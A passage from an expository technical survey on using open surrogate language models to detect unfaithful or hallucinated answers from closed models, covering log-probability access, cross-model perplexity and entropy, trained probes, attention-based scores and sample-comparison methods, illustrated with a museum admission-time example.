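# Surrogate models for checking the faithfulness of language models that cannot be inspected

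## What it means to check a model you cannot inspect

In a surrogate check, someone judges one language model's text by running a second model over it. The method exists because companies sell access to many of the most capable language models without releasing them. Customers send text through an interface (an API) and get text back. The company keeps the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its output, and any record of the model's internal activity while it wrote. That activity would be useful to a checker because several research groups have found signs of error in it. The model that wrote the text is called the generator, and it is closed if the checker cannot see its weights or internal activity. The surrogate is an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. The checker runs the closed model's text through the surrogate and examines the surrogate's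 internal activity instead.

Suppose a visitor-information service runs on a closed model. Along with each question, the service supplies the relevant museum's notice:

> The museum opens Tuesday to Sunday from 10 am to 5 pm. Last admission is at 4.15 pm. Children under 12 enter free.

A visitor asks how late she can arrive on a Saturday and still get in. The model might return either of these:

- The odd answer: "Past quarter after four of a Saturday, the door takes in nobody new."
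- The fluent answer: "Last admission on Saturdays is at 4.30 pm."

The oddly worded answer agrees with the notice, while the fluent one, which could come from a museum website, is wrong by fifteen minutes. The visitor sees only one answer and does not see the notice. A person with both the answer and the notice could compare them in seconds, but a service that answers thousands of questions a day needs an automatic check.

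### Levels of access

The checks that are possible depend first on what the provider returns. At the lowest level of access, the provider returns only text. At the middle level, it also returns probabilities for some tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These probabilities usually come as logarithms, which are zero for a certainty and more negative for less likely tokens. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for users of Google's Gemini models, gives the example of a model classifying a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. The token "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, or about 98 per cent, and "Positive" has −4.8219, which is below 1 per cent. The interface in that guide returned the log-probability of each token the model chose and of up to 20 alternatives.

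Twenty alternatives are a small part of a vocabulary, but they support more than they might seem to. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, show why for questions with a fixed set of answers. A model computes the log-probability of a token t as z · uₜ − k, where z is the model's last internal vector, uₜ is a vector belonging to that token, and k is a constant that depends on the whole vocabulary. An outsider cannot recover k from a short list. It is the same for every token, though, so it drops out of a difference:

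log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (u_yes − u_no)

The checker can therefore measure how likely a closed model is to answer "yes", then delete one sentence from the prompt, ask again, and measure the change. Repeating this for each sentence shows which ones affected the output, but not how the model used them.

That requires the third level, full internals. These include the hidden states, which are the vectors a model computes at each layer for each token, and the attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token when processing the current one. Anyone can record both from an open model. Dong writes that with log-probabilities the model's reasoning "is no longer a black box". This is an overstatement, because a log-probability shows how strongly the model favoured a word but not why.

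The middle level has been shrinking. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their comparison because, they write, those families give users no log-probabilities. For Claude the documentation points the same way. In Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a page on reaching Claude through OpenAI's software library, both log-probability parameters carry the entry "Ignored": the request goes through and the numbers do not come back. (The page covers that library only, and not Anthropic's own interface.)

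The statement is too broad for GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 accepts requests for log-probabilities only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", which makes it answer without first writing out reasoning. Such requests always fail for the older gpt-5, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although for a time requests for two or more alternatives per token crashed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

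The same condition now rules out OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters unless reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, so a checker can presumably still get log-probabilities from them, but only with reasoning switched off.

Google made log-probabilities available for Gemini, then removed them from newer models within little more than a year. Dong announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. Later J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why the newer models returned none. The reply was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. A forum reply is weak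 evidence of a company's policy, but it is consistent with an error message that another user posted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* after two preview models suddenly rejected a request they had accepted until that day.

Such changes break working systems. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini had to remove log-probabilities from the request and asked what else could be used to score confidence. Anyone building a check for closed models today is best off assuming the lowest level of access, where only the text is certain to be returned.

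### Three senses of "faithful"

An answer has source faithfulness if the document or context that the generator received supports it. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question from passages fetched for it. Each example consists of a question q, a set of passages C, an answer y made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, and a label of 0 or 1 that records whether the answer contains a hallucination relative to C. Hallucination is the literature's common word for invented or unsupported content. The definition compares the answer only with C, so whether the answer is true in the world does not affect the label.

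Researchers differ on what counts as unfaithful. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) adopts a definition under which an unfaithful output directly contradicts its source. Xiong and colleagues also count details that the passages do not support. Suppose the museum's assistant gave the right admission time but added that the café stays open until six, which the passages do not mention. The answer would be unfaithful only under the second definition. That definition is stricter, and more useful to a visitor who might plan her evening around the café.

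Factuality is truth about the world, whatever the context contains. An answer can easily be faithful to its source without being factual, or the reverse. Suppose the museum moved its last admission to 4 pm a month ago and nobody updated the notice. The odd answer would then be faithful to the notice but false, while "4 pm" would be true but unfaithful to the notice. Researchers test the two properties on different material. Chatterjee and colleagues tested source faithfulness on SQuAD and RACE, where each question comes with a passage, and factuality on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

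A model's explanation or written-out chain of reasoning has reasoning faithfulness if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose the closed model gives the odd answer and adds that it took the time from the notice. That may be true, but the model may also have learned the museum's hours from a website during training, and would then have given the same time without the notice. In that case the answer has source faithfulness but the explanation lacks reasoning faithfulness, and comparing the answer with the notice cannot reveal this. Xiong and colleagues raise the same worry about models that judge other models' answers, because the reasons they offer can be plausible without reflecting how they reached the verdict. With closed models, even the text of the reasoning can be missing. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's library does not return Claude's thinking at all, and points users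 to Anthropic's own interface for features that include a summary of that thinking.

These differences determine how much a second model can contribute. The label for source faithfulness depends on the question, the passages and the answer, all of which the checker has. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) bases its method on this point: whether an answer matches its source does not depend on which model wrote it, so another model can in principle check. For factuality, the surrogate can add only what it has learned itself. For reasoning faithfulness, the argument fails because the label depends on events inside the closed model, and Chlenski and colleagues found that models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the input drove it.

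### The surrogate procedure

A check of source faithfulness runs as follows.

1. The checker joins the question, the notice and the answer into one text, laid out much as the closed model would have received and continued it. The match is never quite exact, since the provider may have added instructions that nobody outside can see. Length can also be a problem. Singh and colleagues cut their source documents to 1,200 characters in training, which would leave the museum notice whole but could remove the one clause of a long contract that supports an answer.

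2. The checker runs the surrogate once over this text by teacher forcing. When a model writes, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. Under teacher forcing the text already exists and the model picks nothing. At each position in the answer the surrogate computes P(yₜ | q, C, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the probability of the token that actually comes next, given the question, the notice and the answer so far. Take the fluent answer at the point where the surrogate has read "Last admission on Saturdays is at 4." It may strongly favour "15". The checker notes the probability that "30" received, and the surrogate reads on with "30" in place. Since every token is known in advance, one pass covers the whole text.

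3. During that pass the checker records what the surrogate computed: the probability of each answer token, the hidden states at one or more layers, and the attention weights, which show for instance how much the surrogate drew on "4.15" in the notice while it processed "4.30" in the answer.

4. The checker turns these records into one number, here a score that rises with the suspicion that the answer is unfaithful. The simplest recipe averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and reverses the sign. More elaborate ones pass hidden states or attention to a trained classifier. Singh and colleagues combine eighteen kinds of measurement, and one of these is the verdict of a separate, ready-made hallucination detector, so their score does not come from the surrogate's internals alone.

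5. The checker compares the score with a threshold and flags the answer if it lies above. Where to put the threshold is a practical decision. If a flag merely adds a line asking the visitor to look at the notice, false alarms cost little and the threshold can be low. If a flag blocks the answer, it should be higher.

Much of the literature applies the last three steps to the generator itself. HIDE, the method of Chatterjee and colleagues, measures how strongly the hidden states of the input and output depend on each other and treats weak dependence as a warning. It takes those hidden states from the model that wrote the answer, during generation. A checker can compute the same quantity on a surrogate, but whether it works as well there has to be tested separately, because accuracy in the original setting may not carry over.

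### Probes, task labels and AUROC

Some scores, such as HIDE's, need no training. Others use a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input. The common linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the hidden state and w and b are fitted to examples, and converts the result into a probability that the answer is unfaithful. Training the probe leaves the surrogate unchanged.

To fit a probe, the checker needs task labels, which are judgments by a person or a trusted check that particular examples of the task are faithful or unfaithful. For the museum service, someone would have to compare hundreds of real answers with their notices. Research groups mostly use public collections. One of the most common is RAGTruth, which contains annotated answers, summaries and descriptions of data from six generators, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Singh and colleagues trained their general classifier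 on 72,135 examples from five collections, and a specialised one on 10,563 examples from RAGTruth alone.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfaithful example above a random faithful one. Three unfaithful and four faithful answers make twelve pairs, and a detector that scores the unfaithful answer higher in ten of them has an AUROC of 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. On GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth, Singh and colleagues report 0.849 with either of their two best surrogates, open models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. With either surrogate, the detector would correctly order a random pair of faithful and unfaithful GPT-4 answers about 85% of the time, without access to GPT-4's internals.

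AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers. The museum service cannot use it alone to set a threshold or to predict how many of the flagged answers will be wrong, which also depends on how often the generator errs. A detector's AUROC also varies with the data it is tested on. Across seven surrogates, the general classifier of Singh and colleagues scored between 0.798 and 0.816 on held-out RAGTruth examples, but between 0.733 and 0.768 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection they had kept out of training entirely.

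## Scoring an answer by how probable the surrogate finds it

The probabilities of the answer's own tokens are the easiest to use of everything a checker can record during a teacher-forced pass. Together they make up the surrogate likelihood. A low probability is a reason to suspect the answer. The false "30" in the museum's fluent answer, for example, should receive a low probability.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, call their version of this score cross-model perplexity, or CMP. For an answer of T tokens it is

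CMP = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | q, C, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability that the surrogate assigns to the answer's tokens. Its lowest possible value is 1, which requires a probability of 1 for every token. A perplexity of 5 means that the tokens were, on average, as improbable as picks from five equally likely options.

Suppose the museum's assistant returns only a time, "4.30 pm", and the surrogate splits it into the four tokens "4", ".", "30" and "pm". With invented probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.02 and 0.98, the natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.051, −3.912 and −0.020. Their mean is −1.022, and exp(1.022) is 2.78. Here is the same calculation for two correct answers of the same length:

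| Answer | Token probabilities | Mean log-probability | CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30 pm (wrong) | 0.90, 0.95, 0.02, 0.98 | −1.022 | 2.78 |
| 4.15 pm (right) | 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 | −0.071 | 1.07 |
| A quarter past four (right) | 0.01, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | −1.606 | 4.98 |

The score correctly ranks "4.30 pm" as more suspicious than "4.15 pm". But it ranks "A quarter past four" as the most suspicious, mainly because the surrogate gave a low probability to answers that don't begin with a digit.

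Scoring one model's text with another model's probabilities predates today's closed models. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) traces the method to measures of text quality such as BARTScore, from 2021. In 2023, researchers began using it to catch closed models' errors, and the first results were discouraging.

### A stand-in for GPT-3's probabilities

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) wanted to detect invented facts without consulting a database. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators judged all 1,908 sentences. Of these, 27% were accurate, 33% contained some error and 40% were invented outright.

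GPT-3 returned token probabilities at the time, so the researchers could compare three approaches on the same text. The first used GPT-3's own probabilities. The second used the probabilities that a surrogate, Meta's open model LLaMA, assigned to the text. The third, SelfCheckGPT itself, drew 20 more passages from GPT-3 on the same topic and checked whether they agreed with the original passage, on the theory that facts a model has learned stay the same across samples while details it makes up vary.

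The first two columns below give the area under the precision–recall curve, in per cent, for finding inaccurate and accurate sentences. Chance level is the share of such sentences in the data, which is 73 per cent for inaccurate sentences and 27 per cent for accurate ones. The last column gives the correlation, multiplied by 100, between passages' scores and human judgements of their inaccuracy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

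| Signal | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation over passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3, mean negative log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3, least probable token | 87.5 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA-30B, mean negative log-probability | 75.4 | 41.3 | 21.7 |
| LLaMA-30B, least probable token | 74.0 | 31.1 | −22.8 |
| LLaMA-30B, mean entropy | 80.8 | 43.0 | 33.8 |
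| Repeated sampling, compared by an inference model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Repeated sampling, compared by ChatGPT | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

LLaMA's likelihood was barely better than guessing at finding inaccurate sentences, and its correlation with passage accuracy was less than half that of GPT-3's own probabilities. The open models OPT, GPT-NeoX and GPT-J did worse. Their likelihoods scored between 66 and 69 on inaccurate sentences, below the 73 of a random guess. Their correlations with passage accuracy were about −30 to −39, so they tended to give the more accurate passages lower probabilities.

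Manakul and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences in style. Each model has its own way of writing, so another model may give even common words a low probability. This explains a weak correlation better than a negative one. Accurate passages may also contain more specific dates and places, which a model with less knowledge cannot predict, while vague made-up claims are easy to predict. The group did not test this, but it would fit the results for the LLaMA models, where the correlation rose from −3 at 7 billion parameters to 13 at 13 billion and 22 at 30 billion.

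Repeated sampling clearly outperformed surrogate scoring in 2023, but it works only if the closed model's output varies. Zhao and colleagues at Amazon studied agents that issue tool calls, structured requests such as a refund or a database query. Two closed models repeated the identical call in 94 to 96% of resamples. For these models, agreement among five samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for likelihood-based scores from a surrogate. For models whose samples varied more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, and the surrogate had no clear advantage. Users can easily check which case applies by asking the closed model the same question several times.

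### Borrowing the surrogate's confidence in the question

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, used a surrogate in a different way that is easy to confuse with CMP. As the confidence for each GPT-4 answer, they used the probability that Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, gave to its own answer to the same question. Llama 2 never processed GPT-4's answer. If GPT-4 chose option B while Llama 2 chose C with a probability of 0.9, GPT-4's answer received a confidence of 0.9.

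The number therefore reflects how easy the question was for Llama 2. In the museum case, it would be the same whether the closed model had answered "4.15 pm" or "4.30 pm". A service can use it to help decide which questions to pass to a person, but not to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

The experiment covered 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, with up to 250 questions from each. Its main measure is GPT-4's accuracy on the answers with the highest confidence scores, averaged over every possible share of answers kept. The paper abbreviates this measure as AUC, but it is different from AUROC. Random confidence scores would give GPT-4's overall accuracy, 73.5%.

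| Source of confidence in GPT-4's answers | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 states a number from 0 to 1 | 80.5% |
| Llama 2's probability for its own answer | 82.1% |
| Weighted mixture of the two | 83.4% |
| Stated confidence aggregated over repeated GPT-4 samples | 82.8% |
| Mixture of that aggregate and Llama 2's probability | 84.6% |

The main result of 84.6% depends on sampling GPT-4 repeatedly. Without repeated sampling, adding the surrogate to the stated confidence raised the result from 80.5% to 83.4%. The surrogate did little alone, with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.699 for the mixture.

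Much of the benefit came from breaking ties between answers with the same stated confidence. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions and used only eight different values. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave Llama 2's probability a weight of 0.1%, enough to break these ties, the AUC was already 83.0%.

"Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show: Surrogate Models for Confidence Estimation" attributes the transfer between models to the same questions being difficult for both. GPT-4's correctness on each question correlated more strongly with that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 (0.39) than with that of the 13-billion-parameter version (0.19), and the larger model was the better surrogate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the method scored 86.6%, below the 88.9% for stated confidence. Llama 2 may have been confident in misconceptions that GPT-4 avoided.

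### Cross-model disagreement

Gorbett and Jana returned to scoring the generator's actual answer. They computed CMP and a second signal, cross-model entropy (CME), from the same pass:

CME = −(1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ P(v | q, C, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log P(v | q, C, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here v runs over the surrogate's whole vocabulary. CMP depends on the probability of the token that the generator chose, whereas CME depends on how spread out the surrogate's probabilities are at that position. This difference matters when an answer contains a contradiction. Once the surrogate has processed "Last admission on Saturdays is at 4.", its probabilities for the next token are fixed, so that position adds the same amount to CME whether the answer continues with "15" or "30". If the notice makes the surrogate give "15" a probability close to 1, that position adds little to CME even when the answer is wrong, and the error can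 raise CME only through the tokens that follow it.

The experiments used seven open models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. Some pairs combined a small generator with a larger surrogate, and others combined two models of similar size from different families. Each benchmark had 14 or 15 pairs and up to 2,000 questions. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The models answered TriviaQA's questions both with and without a passage. GSM8K contains mathematical word problems, which the generator solved in up to 256 tokens of written reasoning. In every case the detector had to predict whether the answer was correct.

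The table gives the mean AUROC over all pairs. The first two columns use the generator's own probabilities, which someone checking a closed model would not have.

| Benchmark | Generator's entropy | Generator's perplexity | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
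| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

CMP is clearly ahead on MMLU, where it beat the generator's entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. MMLU is also the one benchmark where wording cannot interfere, because the answer is a single letter and CMP is 1 divided by the probability of that letter. The TriviaQA results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that both signals outperform the generator's own uncertainty across the benchmarks. The generator's entropy beat both signals without a passage, and it beat CMP with one.

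CMP's performance can vary widely between tasks, even with the same pair of models. With OLMo-7B as generator and Qwen-7B as surrogate, CMP scored 0.896 on MMLU, the best result on that benchmark. On TriviaQA with a passage, CMP scored 0.466 with the same pair, slightly worse than guessing, while CME scored 0.843. CMP's lowest score in that setting was 0.421, with Mistral-7B as generator and Qwen-7B as surrogate. Those two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that CMP fails when the surrogate shares the generator's gaps in knowledge.

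A more accurate surrogate helped on only some tasks. On TriviaQA with a passage, CMP improved as the surrogate became more accurate relative to the generator (a correlation of 0.63). MMLU and GSM8K showed no significant relation, and the highest scores on MMLU came from models of similar size but different families. Gorbett and Jana conclude that such models make different confident mistakes, so each can help detect the other's.

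They never tested a surrogate less accurate than the generator. This is a serious gap for anyone checking a leading closed model, since the surrogate will usually be the weaker model.

Letting the surrogate answer the question itself and comparing the two answers as text was more accurate than CMP. Over the pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, this comparison reached an AUROC of 0.756 on MMLU, 0.782 and 0.789 on the two versions of TriviaQA, and 0.898 on GSM8K, against 0.749, 0.679, 0.761 and 0.623 for CMP. CME did not beat the comparison on any benchmark either. The argument for CMP is that one pass over a finished answer takes less compute than writing a new one. The saving is trivial on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, and large on GSM8K, where CMP is also much less accurate.

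### What the score confuses with error

Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that CMP can penalise the phrasing instead of the answer when the surrogate assigns a higher probability to a different phrasing. The 4.98 for "A quarter past four" is an example. They consider CME more robust. The museum's odd answer, "Past quarter after four of a Saturday, the door takes in nobody new", would probably score even worse, because nearly every word in it is an unlikely choice.

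The opposite error is to trust a wrong answer because it is fluent. Zhao and colleagues found that in some kinds of tool call, wrong calls had a higher surrogate likelihood than right ones, because the correct call needed an unusual value and the agent had filled in a generic or default one. A checker who assumed that high likelihood meant correctness would do worse than chance on these calls. Zhao and colleagues recommend using labelled examples from each task to determine whether a high score indicates a right or a wrong call, and warn against assuming that the result from one task holds for another.

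A true statement can contain a word that few models would predict. *Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Charles II, the last Habsburg king of Spain, whose name has a high perplexity even in a true sentence. The proposed method uses several small models, each trained on a different language, and looks for words that are much less probable under the most relevant model than under the others. In the example, the Spanish model gives the false name "Philip" a much lower probability than the other models do, but this doesn't happen with "Charles".

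Across 14 languages, however, the remedy achieved little. The test measured the overlap between the flagged text and the text annotators had marked, as a fraction of their combined extent. The method reached around 0.3, about the same as flagging every word, while other systems reached about 0.6. The scores the method assigned did correlate somewhat with the annotators' judgments, at 0.11 to 0.42 depending on the language, which flagging every word cannot achieve.

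Averaging hides a single wrong token in a long answer. If the surrogate gives 39 tokens a probability of 0.95 and a false "30" a probability of 0.02, CMP is only 1.16. A correct answer of 40 tokens with a probability of 0.80 each has a CMP of 1.25, so it looks more suspicious. Adding up the log-probabilities without dividing by T would instead penalize long answers, because every additional token would make the score worse.

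Scoring an answer by its least probable token worked in the SelfCheckGPT experiment when the probabilities came from GPT-3 itself, but when they came from LLaMA, the correlation over passages became negative. The token to which a surrogate assigns the lowest probability may well be a rare name or an odd turn of phrase.

The average also depends on how the surrogate splits words into tokens. Creo and colleagues point out that the second half of a word is easy to predict once the first half is known, so a surrogate that splits words into more pieces gives a lower mean perplexity for the same text. They therefore kept only the highest value within each word. They also rescaled each model's values using the question, because raw perplexities from different models are not comparable. A checker who switches surrogates therefore cannot keep the old threshold.

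If the surrogate would make the same mistake as the generator, it gives that mistake a high probability. Suppose the closed model confuses last admission with closing time and answers "5 pm". A surrogate that also misreads the notice may give "5 pm" a high probability, and CMP will be low. The MMLU results suggest that using a surrogate from another family may reduce this risk, but two models trained on similar text can still share a misconception.

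The choice of surrogate therefore depends on the method. Shrivastava and colleagues benefited from a surrogate that did poorly on the same questions as GPT-4, because its low confidence then marked GPT-4's likely errors. CMP needs a surrogate that assigns a higher probability to a different answer where the generator is wrong. Neither method works if both models are confidently wrong.

### From correctness to source faithfulness

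These experiments mostly tested whether an answer was correct, and the surrogate often had only its own knowledge to use. Checking faithfulness to a source is easier in one respect, because the surrogate also processes the source. A rare name in the source therefore becomes more predictable when the answer repeats it. Odd wording and dilution in long answers remain just as much of a problem, and the surrogate can still misread the source.

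Of Gorbett and Jana's tests, TriviaQA with a passage is the closest to this situation. CMP performed weakly on it, with an AUROC that averaged 0.656 and ranged from 0.421 to 0.825 across pairs. CME averaged 0.743, with a range of 0.521 to 0.922. These figures transfer only loosely because the answers were at most eight tokens long and the labels recorded correctness. An answer that the generator remembered from training could count as right even if the passage did not support it.

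Checking the tool calls that Zhao and colleagues studied resembles checking source faithfulness in another way, because the surrogate processes both the user's request and the tool's specification, which determine whether a call is right. Zhao and colleagues make no claims about cases that depend on outside facts. Some of the agents were closed models, so the study partly fills the gap left by Gorbett and Jana. With Qwen3-32B as surrogate, plain likelihood had an AUROC between 0.549 and 0.750 across seven collections of calls. A 14-billion-parameter surrogate came within 0.015 of the larger one in all six comparisons, so the smaller model was enough for this signal.

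For calls with arguments, they scored only the tokens that carry a value, such as an amount or a date. The museum service could score only the times, prices and ages in an answer, so that forty harmless words would not hide a wrong "30". This would not help with "quarter after four", where the wording itself carries the value. Comparing the likelihood with and without the notice may help there, since an odd phrase is improbable either way. The service would still need a threshold, even though CMP requires no labels.

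## Reading the surrogate's hidden states and attention

A surrogate likelihood reduces everything the surrogate computed about a token to one number. The same teacher-forced pass also produces the hidden states and attention weights used to compute that number, and a checker can score those instead.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer updates the hidden states by addition:

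Hₗ₊₁ = Hₗ + Aₗ₊₁ + Mₗ₊₁

Here Hₗ holds the hidden states of all tokens after layer l. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens and adds A. The MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, adds M. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. In the museum example, only attention can carry "4.15" from the notice to the position of "4.30" in the answer. The MLP then processes what attention has brought there.

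*Mycelium* (2026), a survey of hallucination detectors, warns that detectors built on such signals are often tied to one architecture, layer or checkpoint. This matters less with a surrogate than with the generator itself, because the checker can keep the same surrogate for years even if the provider suddenly replaces the closed model.

### RAGTruth and natural errors

Most of the evidence on source faithfulness comes from RAGTruth, a set of answers generated by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Annotators marked the exact position of any hallucinated words in each answer. Researchers usually count an answer as unfaithful if any of its words are marked.

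The models made these errors on their own. Many other collections contain errors that someone inserted deliberately, which are much easier to find. Singh and colleagues' detector scored an AUROC of at least 0.997 with every surrogate they tried on HaluEval, where the errors are substituted names and other entities. Their best result on RAGTruth was 0.837.

Answer length can distort results, because a detector may learn that unfaithful answers tend to be longer or shorter. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) controls for this by matching faithful and unfaithful answers by length. After matching, length alone gave an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530. Models in the study also scored 875 RAGTruth answers that they had not written. The combined uncertainty score beat chance for every scoring model, but by less than in the controlled tests.

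### Scores without a trained classifier

The idea of examining a second model's internals when the generator is closed goes back at least to 2024, when Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, proposed two scores that need no trained classifier. The first uses hidden states:

Hidden Score = (1/m) · log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) · Σᵢ log σᵢ

H has one column for each of the m tokens, and the σᵢ are its singular values. The determinant is the square of the volume that the token vectors span. Vectors that point in similar directions span little volume, so the score rises as the hidden states become more varied. LLM-Check treats a high score as a sign of hallucination.

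The second score applies the same idea to attention. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the table of attention weights is triangular, and the determinant of a triangular table is the product of its diagonal. For one attention head, one of the parallel units that each compute their own weights, this gives

Attention Score = (1/m) · Σⱼ log aⱼⱼ

where aⱼⱼ is the weight that token j gives to itself. The score then combines all heads in a layer. Despite the talk of eigenvalues, it measures something simple, namely how much tokens attend to themselves. Since a token's weights add up to 1, more weight on itself leaves less for the rest of the text, including the source.

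Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of an article about a dinosaur documentary. The tokens of the false title, "The Song of Big Al", have a mean log-weight of −5.42, compared with −5.85 for the true title, "The Ballad of Big Al". These means correspond to typical self-attention of about 0.44% and 0.29%.

As printed, both formulas average over the tokens of both the prompt and the answer. The prompt comes first, so its attention weights are the same whatever the answer says. When the document is long, these weights could dominate the average and obscure the few tokens that matter. Averaging over the answer alone would work better.

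Sriramanan and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B over news summaries from five of the six generators in RAGTruth. The table gives the AUROC on balanced sets of faithful and unfaithful summaries.

| Author of the summaries | Attention Score | Hidden Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B itself | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.601 | 0.597 | 0.525 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.570 |
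| Mistral-7B | 0.554 | 0.537 | 0.521 |
| GPT-4 | 0.635 | 0.619 | 0.521 |
| All except Llama-2-7B | 0.583 | 0.572 | 0.533 |

Llama-2-7B did no worse on other models' summaries than on its own, which is encouraging for using a surrogate. But its accuracy could not have dropped much, because 0.583 is already close to guessing.

The 0.635 for GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages in that column are consistent with a set of only 54 summaries, 27 of each kind. For a set that size, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.78, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

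All these figures are also somewhat too high, because Sriramanan and colleagues report the best result over all layers for both internal scores. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and only task labels can show which one is best. The Attention Score varies widely from layer to layer. Sriramanan and colleagues found that as few as five labelled pairs reproduce the general pattern across layers, and they suggest layers 19 to 23 for a model of this size. Choosing a layer this way still requires labels, even though the scores need no training.

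Internal signals did better on a test of factuality in which the surrogate had no source text. On 334 human-labelled passages from the FAVA collection, the Attention Score of Llama-2-7B reached 0.723, against 0.584 for the Hidden Score and 0.532 for perplexity. On a second set of FAVA texts, where the surrogate had sources and GPT-3 had inserted the errors, an entropy score did best, at 0.770, against 0.696 for attention and 0.514 for hidden states. The best score therefore depends on how the errors arose.

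LLM-Check also beat a weak version of repeated sampling on the GPT-3 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT study. Its Attention Score reached 80.0 on inaccurate sentences, compared with 72.8 for repeated sampling and 73.0 for guessing. Sriramanan and colleagues used Llama 2 to compare the samples, whereas Manakul and colleagues had reached 93.4 by using ChatGPT for that step.

Speed is a clearer advantage. On one graphics card, the Attention Score took 0.22 seconds per passage for all 32 layers together and the Hidden Score took 2.72 seconds, while repeated sampling took about 76 seconds.

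Weak likelihood scores on RAGTruth are not peculiar to this study. *TPA* (2025), a paper on a trained detector, lists an AUROC of 0.509 for perplexity with Llama-2-7B and 0.624 with Llama-3-8B. (It prints the same value for Llama-2-13B as for the 7B version, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

### Comparing many answers to one question

Repeated sampling compares answers as text, so "4.15 pm" and "a quarter past four" can look like a disagreement. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (Ding, Hu and Fan, 2026) instead compares the surrogate's hidden states for the answers.

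The checker asks the closed model the same question 10 to 20 times and runs the surrogate over each answer by teacher forcing. From the surrogate's middle layer it records the hidden state of each answer token, shortened to 128 numbers by a fixed random projection. Each answer becomes a cloud of points, one per token, all of equal weight. The distance between two answers is the cost of moving one cloud onto the other as cheaply as possible:

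Dᵢⱼ² = min over P of Σₜₛ Pₜₛ · ‖zᵢₜ − zⱼₛ‖²

Here zᵢₜ is the hidden state of token t in answer i, and Pₜₛ is the weight that moves from token t in one answer to token s in the other. The formula gives the Wasserstein distance between the two answers. Each pair of answers has one distance, so ten answers give 45 distances and twenty give 190.

The first score, AvgWD, is the mean of these distances. The second, EigenWD, measures how they are arranged. Its first step turns distances into similarities,

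Sᵢⱼ = exp(−Dᵢⱼ² / 2b²)

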